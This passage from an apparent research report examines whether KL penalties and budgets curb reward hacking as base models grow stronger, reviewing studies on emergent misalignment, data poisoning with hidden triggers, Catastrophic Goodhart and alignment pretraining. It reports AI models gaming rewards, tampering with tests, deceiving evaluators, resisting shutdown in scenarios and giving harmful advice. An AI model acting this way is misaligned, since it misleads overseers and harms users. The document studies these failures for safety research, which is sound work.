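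### Does training use nats it does not need?

The calculation assumes that training finds the best-scoring policy the limit permits. Real training may fall well short of that policy, and this possibility is the best remaining reason to think the second premise might hold under a hard budget.

One early method is designed to use the whole budget. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert describes the controller from the first paper on tuning language models with human feedback. It compares the current KL divergence with a target and adjusts the coefficient by up to 2% at a time. It raises the coefficient when the divergence is too high and lowers it when the divergence is too low, which lets the model move further. The target is therefore a floor as well as a ceiling. In the example, a controller with a target of 5 nats would lower the coefficient from 0.136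 to 0.079 for the strong model, and the extra divergence would go to the exploit. Cohen and colleagues' agents also used nearly all of their budget.

Such controllers are now unusual. According to Lambert, developers went back to small fixed coefficients, and many recipes for training reasoning models have no KL term at all. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement. Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. When Lambert and colleagues trained agents to use a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set it to zero. In his book, Lambert still calls the KL penalty the most popular form of regularisation, so practice seems to vary a good deal by type of training.

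These recipes usually replace it with a limit on how far the model drifts from the slightly older copy that generated its training answers. This limit keeps individual updates stable but doesn't bound the total distance from a trusted model, since many small steps in one direction can add up to any distance.

Even where a recipe includes a penalty, the software may not apply it as written. Computing the exact KL divergence over all possible answers is infeasible, so programs estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of doing this. One adds the sampled log-ratio directly to the training loss, but its gradient averages exactly zero, so it exerts no systematic pull towards the reference policy. The version in the widely used algorithm GRPO does exert a pull, but its gradient differs from that of the stated objective. Setting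 the coefficient to 0.2 therefore may not produce the policy that the formula predicts.

With no penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scoring answer, whichever base model training starts from. In the example, that answer is the exploit. The base model affects only how training moves toward that policy and how far it gets before it stops.

Dropping the penalty seems to be a bad idea when rewards are learned from human preferences. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with an ordinary reward model, a policy trained without the penalty moved far from the reference policy and performed much worse than one trained with it. It also reports that the penalty was unnecessary once the reward model had been retrained to give cautious scores. Lambert gives a similar explanation for the newer recipes, which use verifiable rewards from automatic checks such as running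 code against tests. He considers these rewards much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models.

### RL's Razor

Reinforcement learning may also keep a model close to its starting point even when the training objective doesn't require it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an already post-trained model, on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They rewarded only success or failure and used no KL term. Reinforcement learning matched fine-tuning on example answers on the new task, with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model, and the model lost less of its earlier abilities.

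To find the cause, four training methods were compared on the science questions. Two trained on answers the model had just generated, and two on answers from elsewhere. In each pair, only one method also learned from wrong answers, which made little difference. The methods that used the model's own answers stayed closer to the starting model, presumably because such training can only reinforce things the model already does reasonably often.

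Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, when rewards are 0 or 1 and the set of available policies meets certain conditions, this kind of training converges to the perfect-scoring policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. Under that policy, failing answers have zero probability, and every passing answer's probability is the starting model's multiplied by the same factor.

In a pass/fail version of the example, good behaviour and the exploit both pass. Training moves the weak model 4.6 nats and the strong model 0.7. The exploit's final probability is one in 10,000 in the weak model and one in 500,000 in the strong one. With a budget of 5 nats, the strong model would leave 4.3 unused, because by then every answer gets full marks. Here the second premise holds, and the optimistic argument works even with a hard ceiling.

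With the original scores, a preference for the closest perfect-scoring policy fails again. Good behaviour scores 1 and the exploit scores 2, so a policy must always exploit to get a perfect score. The closest such policy is 13.8 nats from either model. Preferring the closest one doesn't help when all of them exploit, although training may end before it reaches one.

How often honest attempts pass determines which version is closer to real training. On a hard programming problem, honest code might pass the tests 30% of the time, while code that tampers with the tests always passes. Each reward is 0 or 1, but the exploit's average reward is much higher. If a stronger model raises the honest pass rate to 95%, most of that advantage disappears. This is a point in favour of stronger models, but it holds only as long as developers don't respond by giving them harder problems.

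The experiments also measured forgetting rather than exploitation, and all the language tests used one small model. Shenfeld and colleagues say that the behaviour of much larger models remains unknown. Their work shows that reinforcement learning tends to find high-scoring solutions close to the starting model, but not that stronger models leave more of their budget unused when an exploit is available.

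### When hacks gain ground among passing answers

In the pass/fail example, the ratio of exploits to good behaviour stays exactly as it was in the reference policy. In a neural network this need not happen, because changing one weight alters the probability of many answers at once. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when hacks, meaning wrong answers that an automatic checker accepts, become a larger share of the accepted answers. They model training as a smooth climb up the average reward and assume that the checker accepts every correct answer. The hacked share grows whenever

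(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q·‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions of weight change that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers respectively, and q is the current share of hacks among accepted answers. The term with q is never negative, and it arises because hacks contribute to the training signal in proportion to how common they are. The other term, which the paper calls leakage, is positive when the weight changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct ones.

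A stronger base model should weaken the q term, because good behaviour makes up more of what passes. In the example, q is 50 times lower in the strong model. But nothing in the condition makes leakage smaller in a stronger model, and leakage alone can start the growth even when hacks are very rare.

The speed of the shift is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of all answers that pass. The speed falls towards zero as p approaches 1, so a model whose answers soon all pass has less time to drift towards hacks, which fits the optimistic view.

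Moya and colleagues also show that no method can reliably suppress hacks while preserving correct answers if it uses only the model and the checker's verdicts. The same training records could arise in two different worlds, with the correct answers in one being the hacks in the other. KL regularisation is such a method, so it can keep rare outputs rare without distinguishing exploits from correct solutions. They propose auditing some accepted answers for correctness and using the results to correct the training signal. In their language-model experiment, the checker's reward rose while correctness fell, and the audits reversed the trend.

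### Stopping early

Developers can also leave some of the budget unused by stopping a run early. In the original example, both models move away from the reference policy as developers gradually lower the penalty coefficient from a very high value. Good behaviour first becomes more common, then gives way to the exploit. In the weak model, good behaviour peaks at 83% after 4.4 nats, by which point the exploit has reached 8%. In the strong model, it peaks at 99.7% after 0.7 nats, with the exploit at 0.1%. If developers stop at the peak, the stronger model is both more useful and much safer.

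The peak is hard to recognise because nothing in the reward curve marks it. The average proxy reward there is exactly 1 in both models and is still rising towards 2. Wahi (2026) argues more generally, in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, that true performance can start to decline before the proxy stops improving, so a stopping rule needs evidence that the optimiser has not been able to influence.

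A fixed number of training steps is a poor substitute. A stronger model would probably reach good behaviour earlier in the run, and the remaining steps would then push it towards whatever scores higher. In that respect, a fixed run length behaves more like a ceiling than a penalty. Training can reinforce an exploit only after it turns up. Lambert shows a reasoning run of about a million episodes. If the model's starting probabilities did not change, an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per episode would appear about once in such a run, and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance would appear about a thousand times.

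### Rewards that can be wrong by any amount

The fixed coefficient did well in the example partly because the exploit scored only 2. If it scored 3 and the coefficient stayed at 0.2, the exploit's final probability would be 57% in the weak model and 4% in the strong one. At a score of 4, it would be over 99% in the weak model and 87% in the strong one. The strong model would still be safer, but neither would be much use. Under the quantilizer, the exploit's probability stays at 0.01% throughout.

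*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the extreme version of this problem, in which the proxy reward equals the true reward plus a heavy-tailed error. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of very large errors falls off more slowly than any exponential. The paper proves that the average proxy reward can then be made arbitrarily high with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true reward is not also heavy-tailed, it hardly improves.

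Suppose, for example, that one answer in 10¹⁸ scores a million points or more because of an error in the reward. Raising the probability of such answers to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 points to the average reward. This takes only 0.0003 nats, because the model behaves as before in all but one of every 100,000 answers. Even rarer answers with higher scores would add more reward per nat.

This undermines a fixed coefficient as well as a hard budget. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post by the same researchers, notes that reward minus penalty then has no maximum. The argument doesn't depend on how good the base model is, so the problem remains even if good behaviour requires less divergence from it. Under a hard ceiling, Kwa and colleagues think true reward will probably end up near zero, because once the severity of the hacking determines the score, an optimiser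 loses little by letting ordinary answers get worse. They support this with an informal model, not a proof.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training would still have to find one. A reader of the post objected that scores high enough to distort training would be obvious outliers. The researchers called the objection fair and changed "impossible" to "difficult" in a claim about detecting the problem from the policy's behaviour.

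Their tests of real reward models were also fairly reassuring. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, and used the larger, which has 7 billion parameters, to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. They then searched for sequences that the larger model would score unusually highly. Giving the best one a 1% probability would have been a very poor use of a budget, taking 13.35 nats to raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

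A reward with a maximum, such as a pass/fail reward, rules out the problem entirely. But capping a reward can do harm. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would ignore very large gains and losses if its reward were capped. They expect heavy-tailed errors to be more likely when rewards depend on open-ended outcomes in the real world.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit if true quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to it. Gao and colleagues observed a decline instead, and Kwa and colleagues suspect the reason is that errors and quality are related in practice.

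### Limits that follow the largest change

Because KL divergence is an average, it barely rises when an answer becomes far more probable but remains rare. The online post suggests capping how much more likely any single action can become, much as a quantilizer does. It says the optimised policy would then still have positive true utility, even with heavy-tailed errors.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, work out a family of limits between the two. They use Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α:

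D_α(π‖ρ) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ ρ(x)·(π(x)/ρ(x))^α.

Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL divergence as α approaches 1. As α approaches infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest factor by which any answer has become more likely. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed Rényi budget keeps the average reward finite, which a KL budget does not. In their experiments, which included deliberate attacks on the reward model, the proxy reward also tracked a better measure of quality more closely at higher values of α.

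The order makes a large difference in the three-behaviour example. A limit of 5 nats lets the one-in-a-million exploit reach 41% if the limit is on KL divergence, 1.2% if it is on Rényi divergence of order 2, and 0.015% if it is on the largest single increase. These maximums depend only on the exploit's starting probability, so they don't rise when good behaviour takes fewer nats. Such limits are therefore better suited to a succession of stronger models, provided the good behaviour is common enough to begin with. Under the strictest of the three, 5 nats can make a behaviour at most about 148 times as likely, which is enough for behaviour that starts at 1% but far too little for behaviour that starts at one in a million.

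### Why distance alone cannot rank two models

Wahi finds that in training, best-of-n selection and prompt rewriting, a system's distance from its reference policy puts an upper bound on the damage from exploiting its reward, but doesn't show which of two systems has exploited its reward more. If the proxy's errors span a range of width M, moving d nats from the reference policy can change the average error by at most M·√(d/2).

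At 2 nats the bound equals M, the most that the average error could change, so the bound gives no guarantee for a ceiling of 5 nats. At 0.7 nats the bound is 59% of M, but in the three-behaviour example the strong model's average error changes by only 0.2% of M at that distance. The bound holds for every proxy with errors of that size, and most proxies are better than the worst case.

A small counterexample shows why there can be no ranking. Three outputs are equally likely and all worthless, but the proxy gives one point to the second. One system moves 0.280 nats, mostly by favouring the first output, and its average error falls from 0.33 to 0.15. Another moves only 0.013 nats, about 20 times less, but towards the second output, and its average error rises to 0.40.

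Wahi also computes an example with five outputs, two flawed proxies and a base policy whose average true reward is 0.31. When the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, optimising it first raises the true reward to 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 as those outputs become more common. When the proxy instead overrates a worthless output that the base policy already produces half the time, both training and best-of-n selection lower the true reward from the start, so even a small budget does harm.

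## Whether bad behaviour also becomes easier to bring out

The third premise of the optimistic argument is that exploits do not become easier to bring out as fast as good behaviour does. One reason to doubt this is that the same mechanism could make both easier. A stronger model needs little training to behave well because it has already learned so much from its training text. But that text also contains liars, quacks and people who cheat on tests, and a model that predicts it well has learned about them too. The program-length measure that Vergara-Browne and colleagues define works just as well with a scoring rule that rewards sabotage.

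The premise would fail even if good and bad behaviour became likelier by exactly the same factor. In the three-behaviour example, the weak model starts with good behaviour at 1% and the exploit at one in a million. If both become ten times likelier, each takes 2.3 fewer nats to bring out. With a penalty coefficient of 0.2, the exploit's final probability rises from 0.9% to 1.4%, because its odds relative to good behaviour stay the same while neutral answers become less likely. With a hard budget of 5 nats, it rises from 13% to 37%.

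In most of the relevant experiments, researchers show a model examples of bad behaviour and record how fast and how widely that behaviour spreads. This tests how readily a disposition comes out, but not the search a model must also do to find a loophole during reinforcement learning.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an already post-trained OpenAI model, on about 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained unmentioned security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated wiping out humanity.

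*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and that it did not arise when the training code was secure or when the data presented the insecure code as educational. The flawed code alone therefore does not explain the effect. The model seems to have learned something about the sort of assistant that would slip flaws into a user's program.

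The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original study's misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions its researchers picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Later experiments got the effect from much smaller interventions. Turner and colleagues (2025) used other narrow data, such as risky financial advice, and trained only a rank-1 adapter, which changes a weight matrix by a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, say that such adapters, placed in only a few layers, consistently produce emergent misalignment in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. So training a few parameters can bring out the disposition,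 as it could with arithmetic, but the change may not be small in nats. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which uses the same set-up on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, amplifies the rank-1 adapter's effect with a scaling factor of 256.

A model trained on bad financial advice can learn to behave badly in general, because the training data fits both that general solution and the narrow one of giving only bad financial advice. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two, and according to Kaczér and colleagues, the general solution needs a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. A KL penalty suppressed the broad misconduct, but the misconduct returned after very little further training without the penalty.

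Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule could produce a narrower solution, in which a model learns the bad behaviour it is trained on but its general conduct stays the same. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules, including ones that repeatedly raise and lower the rate. They found no run that was clearly better behaved at a similar or lower training loss. They ran this test on only one model and one dataset, so another method may still find a narrow solution.

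The general solution is smaller in weights but could well be larger in nats, because it changes the answers to almost every kind of question, while the narrow solution changes only the answers about finance.

### Reward hacking as the narrow behaviour

Insecure code and bad medical advice don't count as exploits in this report, because nobody was optimising a score. Domingues and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of reward hacking, which is closer to an exploit. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of it in harmless tasks, and MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in the company's production reinforcement learning. In both studies, learning to game the reward also made models misaligned outside those tasks.

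If that is how exploits usually behave, their starting probability understates the harm they can do. A budget might let a coding agent tamper with its tests on one task in ten. That may be tolerable if the only harm is some bad code, but less so if the same training also makes the agent deceptive in conversations that involve no tests. However, Schreiber and Goldstein report that Taylor and colleagues found this effect weak or absent in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and stronger in larger models.

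### What a KL penalty did to it

Kaczér and colleagues come closest to testing emergent misalignment under a conservatism limit. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four kinds of subtly harmful answers, with and without a KL penalty (coefficient 0.1) for diverging from the original model. The table gives the percentage of answers that an AI judge rated misaligned, first on general questions and then on questions like those in training.

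| Training data | General, no penalty | General, penalty | Same subject, no penalty | Same subject, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty removed about 90% of the broad misconduct in every case, but only 31% to 62% of the narrow misconduct that the data taught directly. This is encouraging for anyone who relies on a fixed coefficient, because penalizing divergence first removes side effects that the training objective does not reward.

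The KL penalty may simply have slowed learning, so its effect doesn't establish that broad misconduct requires more nats than narrow misconduct. Schreiber and Goldstein found that, with insecure code, models had learned on average 93% of the task before broad misalignment appeared. Training GPT-4o at 3% of the usual learning rate, without a KL penalty, removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

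The rates do give a lower bound on the divergence. Before fine-tuning, 0.08% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. Raising that to 4.0%, as the code data did, requires a divergence of at least 0.12 nats per answer, and raising it to 26.3% requires at least 1.3 nats. A ceiling of several nats per answer would allow both increases.

The prompts on which the developer measures divergence also matter. Kaczér and colleagues computed their penalty on the training examples, which is the usual and convenient choice, but the broad misconduct appeared on other prompts. A budget measured only on training prompts does not directly limit the model's behaviour on others.

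The penalty also hindered harmless learning. One test swapped the meanings of arithmetic signs, so that correct answers were very unlikely under the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the swapped versions, compared with 0% or 1% for training with the penalty. The penalty did not hinder learning on questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of.

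### Do larger models pick it up faster?

Evidence on model size began with data poisoning, in which someone slips harmful examples into otherwise ordinary training data. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found larger models more vulnerable in some settings. In one experiment, the attack made a model with 770 million parameters misclassify 40% of negative reviews, and models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misclassify nearly all of them. In another experiment, however, the largest model was the least affected.

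Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, using 24 safety-trained open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 examples, at most 100 of them harmful. Depending on the dataset, the harmful examples contained compliant answers to dangerous requests, slanted answers about Joe Biden, or code that had a security hole only when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

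Larger models learned more of the harmful behaviour from the same data. After five passes through the data, harmfulness on dangerous requests, scored from 0 to 1, rose by 0.063 for each unit increase in the logarithm of model size. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger scores about 0.15 higher. The trend was weaker but still statistically significant for political slant, and not significant for the hidden security hole. In the Gemma 2 family, the trend was probably reversed.

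Bowen and colleagues note that this could mean larger models are especially easy to corrupt, or only that they learn everything from fewer examples. They suggest checking whether the size trend is stronger for harmful behaviour than for benign behaviour, which would test the symmetry argument directly. Their own experiments trained models to do harmful things, so they don't allow this comparison.

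When models were poisoned during pre-training, by contrast, larger ones took about as many poisoned documents to corrupt as smaller ones. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger that produced useless output in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and 100 were not. The largest model was trained on far more clean text, so the poisoned share of its training data was about a twentieth of the smallest model's.

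The closest tests from 2026 concern emergent misalignment, and their results conflict. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models, from 4 to 671 billion parameters, on both secure and insecure code, and compared the two versions of each model. Only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and a Qwen3 model (235 billion), became significantly more misaligned in both of their runs. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and severity was 0.67. All 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice instead of code became misaligned, and the correlation rose to 0.90.

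Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much its misconduct changed after training. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and scored the change in eight kinds of misconduct, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Ministral 3, with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.57, while a Llama model five times its size scored 0.31. Within the Qwen3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.24 and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.20.

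The studies may disagree partly because they tested models of different sizes. No model in the second study had more than 70 billion parameters, whereas both of the consistently affected open models in the first had more than 200 billion. There are also signs that the training recipe matters more than size. The two newest models that Domingues and colleagues tested, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, were the least affected, with scores of 0.08 and 0.001. The Qwen result may be an artefact, because the adapters did not modify an important part of that model's unusual architecture. Gemma 4 became considerably more deceptive despite its low overall score.

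Even a firm trend with size would not show that misconduct takes fewer nats in larger models, because these studies hold the training data fixed and measure behaviour afterwards. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Chua and colleagues in which bad medical data made Qwen3-32B misaligned about 42% of the time, against 0% to 9% for the 8-billion version. If both models started at one in a thousand, reaching 42% takes at least 2.2 nats and reaching 9% takes at least 0.3. On that assumption, the larger model misbehaved more because it had moved further from its starting point, and a hard budget of 0.3 nats would have capped both at about 9%.

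So a size trend of this kind is a concern mainly for developers who fix the number of examples or training steps. Under a KL ceiling, the probability of misconduct before training is what matters, and these experiments were not designed to compare it across model sizes.

### Drifting back towards pre-training

Good and bad behaviour would not be equally easy to bring out if fine-tuned models tended to move back towards one of them. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models move back towards whatever they learned in pre-training, because there is far more pre-training data than alignment data. They call this elasticity, by analogy with a spring.

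In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama models in stages, saved a copy at each stage, and collected each copy's answers. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers produced a lower training loss than training earlier copies on later ones' answers. This held in every comparison, across three models and three datasets. In another experiment, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster.

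This reversion was stronger in the larger of the Qwen models compared (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models pre-trained on more data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that more deeply aligned models revert faster because they have moved further from their stable pre-trained state. Schreiber and Goldstein similarly found that models that behaved better initially deteriorated more. They caution that this may reflect sensitivity to fine-tuning in general, and a model that starts with a high score can also drop further.

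The pull is towards what the model learned in pre-training, whether good or bad. Ji and colleagues ran the same test with positive and negative film reviews, where neither is more ethical, and got the same pattern. The effect looks worse than symmetry between good and bad behaviour because safety training is what gets lost, but the same pull would protect good conduct if pre-training had made it the default.

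Their theory is stated partly in terms of KL divergence. It predicts that training a model on new data changes its divergence from each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. A conservatism budget instead measures the trained model's divergence from its reference policy. The experiments measured losses and behaviour scores.

The difference matters because counting examples and counting nats can rank the same models' safety in opposite orders. Suppose light safety training leaves a harmful behaviour with a probability of 1% and heavier training leaves it at 0.01%. Making the behaviour certain takes 4.6 nats from the first model and 9.2 from the second, even if the second loses its safety after fewer examples. Deep alignment that a few hundred examples can undo may still hold up well under a KL ceiling measured from the aligned model.

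Zhang and colleagues looked for traces of pre-training in emergent misalignment. They compared how harmful each misaligned model's answers were, question by question, with how harmful the pre-trained model's were. The average correlation was about 0.3. Narrow fine-tuning therefore seems to bring back some of what the pre-trained model would have said, but most of the variation in harmfulness between questions comes from something else.

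### Changing what the base model expects of an AI

If pre-training affects behaviour this strongly, developers could try to use it to make good conduct more likely. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. They then gave the base models scenarios with two options, one of which was a misaligned action such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving evaluators.

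The base model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the text lowered that rate to 31%. Adding synthetic documents in which AIs behave badly, about 1% of the training text, raised it to 51%, and adding a similar amount in which AIs behave well lowered it to 9%. The good documents also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on scenarios that none of them covered, while the bad ones made no difference there.

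Much of the improvement remained after post-training. When instructed in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs was also less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text.

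These choice rates translate roughly into nats. Making the aligned choice certain takes at least 0.6 nats for the ordinary base model and 0.09 for the one trained on good examples. Making the misaligned choice certain takes at least 0.8 nats for the ordinary model and 2.4 for the other. Training on good examples made good behaviour easier to bring out and bad behaviour harder, and the optimistic argument depends on both changes.

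However, this result was almost guaranteed, because the test had only two options and one could become more likely only if the other became less likely. In open-ended work, a base model can make both good behaviour and a rare exploit more likely by making useless answers less likely. The model also already chose the misaligned option in these scenarios nearly half the time, which is very different from an exploit that starts with a probability of one in a million.

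Tice and colleagues also report that the good documents did not prevent emergent misalignment after later narrow fine-tuning. Their experiment shows that choosing the training text can break the symmetry between good and bad behaviour. Because all the models were the same size, it does not show that a stronger model would do so on its own. A larger model trained on more of the web, without such selection, learns whatever that text implies about AI.

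### Measuring both in the same model

The third premise requires comparing the probability of good behaviour, g, with that of the exploit, e, under the same reference policy. Making the exploit certain takes ln(g/e) more nats than making good behaviour certain. In the three-behaviour example, this gap is 9.2 nats in the weak model and 13.1 in the strong one. The optimistic argument holds only if the gap widens as models get stronger, and under a hard budget even a widening gap is not enough.

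Researchers can compare how often each behaviour appears only when both are fairly common. For rare exploits, they can write out an answer that uses the exploit and measure the probability the model assigns to it, even if the model is very unlikely to produce it unprompted. Measuring how many examples each behaviour takes to learn would not settle the question, because a larger model may learn both faster while the gap between them stays the same.

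*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) does something close to this. It takes pairs of fixed answers to the same question, one aligned and one misaligned, and calculates how fine-tuning changes their relative log-likelihood. After training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, the relative log-likelihood shifted towards the misaligned answer in nine of ten validation pairs, by about 0.29 on average. But this is the shift caused by fine-tuning, while the premise is about the gap before optimisation starts and how that gap differs between weaker and stronger models.

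The same method could measure that gap across a family of base models, and again after fine-tuning each one on the same examples, since most developers use a fine-tuned model as the reference policy. It would need many wordings of each behaviour, because an exploit's probability is the sum over every way of carrying it out. A stronger model may also be able to produce versions that the researchers didn't think to write down.

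## Larger models trained against the same flawed judge

No published experiment seems to have measured that gap across a family of models, but researchers can test for it less directly by training models of several sizes against the same flawed judge and comparing how far each model's score rises above its real quality. If the KL divergence needed for exploits falls faster with model size than the KL divergence needed for good behaviour, larger models should show more exploitation after the same number of nats. The closest experiment, from 2022, found almost no difference. Later results are mostly similar, with one partial exception from 2026, but none of these studies compares models at equal KL divergence under a fixed judge.

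### A stand-in for human opinion

In the 2022 experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. The policies started as GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations, and the team measured KL divergence from that starting point. Some runs used reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty in the size comparison, and others used best-of-n sampling.

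One of their test questions asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Given 10 answers to choose from, a judge with 12 million parameters picks "A sponge". Given 100, it picks a description of a tornado, which it scores nearly four times as high, although the true score drops from 0.48 to −0.34. Given 30,000, it picks a pothole, and the true score recovers to 0.55. Single questions are erratic like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and A and B are constants fitted to the data, the gain in true reward is

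d·(A − B·d) for best-of-n sampling, and

d·(A − B·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

A sets how fast the true reward climbs at first, and B sets how soon it turns down. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = A/(2B) for best-of-n sampling and at d = e^(A/B − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, so no theory guarantees them. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results out to about 10 nats.

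### Five times larger, exploited about as much

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of policy size by optimising policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter judge. True reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies. The gap between the judge's score and the true score, which Gao and colleagues use to measure exploitation, was also almost the same. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less before its peak, most clearly under best-of-n sampling. They found similar results with a judge 250 times larger.

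The larger policy didn't over-optimise substantially faster per nat, although the researchers had thought it might. After the same number of reinforcement learning steps, the 6-billion-parameter policy had also moved fewer nats from its starting point than the smaller one.

This result contradicts the pessimistic argument's prediction, at least at this scale. It doesn't give the optimistic argument much support either, because the larger model exploited the judge just as much under the same budget and gained less. A developer who cares only about the measured true reward would still give both policies the same budget, since that reward peaks at the same point for both. But the "true" reward here is itself a model's score, and Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. If exploitation does some harm that this score misses,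 the larger policy should have the smaller budget.

As an invented example, suppose the smaller policy gains d − 0.2d² and the larger one gains 0.6d − 0.12d². Both gains peak at 6.25 nats, at 1.25 points for the smaller policy and 0.75 for the larger. Now suppose each unit of d also adds 0.2 points of unmeasured harm for both policies. The best stopping point moves to 4 nats for the smaller policy and 2.8 for the larger. The larger policy gains less from each further nat, so the harm outweighs the gain sooner.

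### Why the spare nats did not show up as exploitation

In the earlier three-behaviour example, the strong model exploited its reward more than the weak one under the same hard budget, but that did not happen here. The difference may be due to how the judge's errors are distributed. The example has a single rare exploit with a large bonus, whereas a small reward model is probably a little wrong about nearly every answer.

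Suppose that under the reference policy, true quality and the judge's error are independent and both follow bell curves, with standard deviations s and u. For this case, Gao and colleagues show that optimisation divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances. It follows that a budget of K nats buys

true gain = √(2K) · s²/√(s² + u²), and

gap = √(2K) · u²/√(s² + u²).

At 5 nats, with s and u both equal to 1, the gain and the gap are both 2.2. If a stronger model's answers vary less in quality, so that s is 0.7, the gain falls to 1.3 while the gap rises only to 2.6. Some of the budget shifts towards the judge's errors, but a change that small could easily go unnoticed in an experiment with two model sizes. With a fixed penalty coefficient, the stronger model would stop at 3.7 nats and the gap would stay at 2.2.

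This simple picture is incomplete because it implies that true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the judge's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the judge keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

Gao and colleagues tentatively explain the lack of a size effect using the Bayesian view of KL penalties from Korbak and colleagues. On that view, the initial policy is a prior belief about which answers are good, the reward is the evidence, and the trained policy combines the two. They suggest that a larger policy may just model the human demonstrations more accurately. If so, two policies fine-tuned on the same demonstrations have roughly the same prior, and an answer that fools the judge would be about equally likely under each. The larger policy would then have to move about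 as far from its starting point as the smaller one to exploit the judge. This explanation depends on the shared demonstrations, so it may not cover today's reference policies, which often come out of much longer and more varied post-training.

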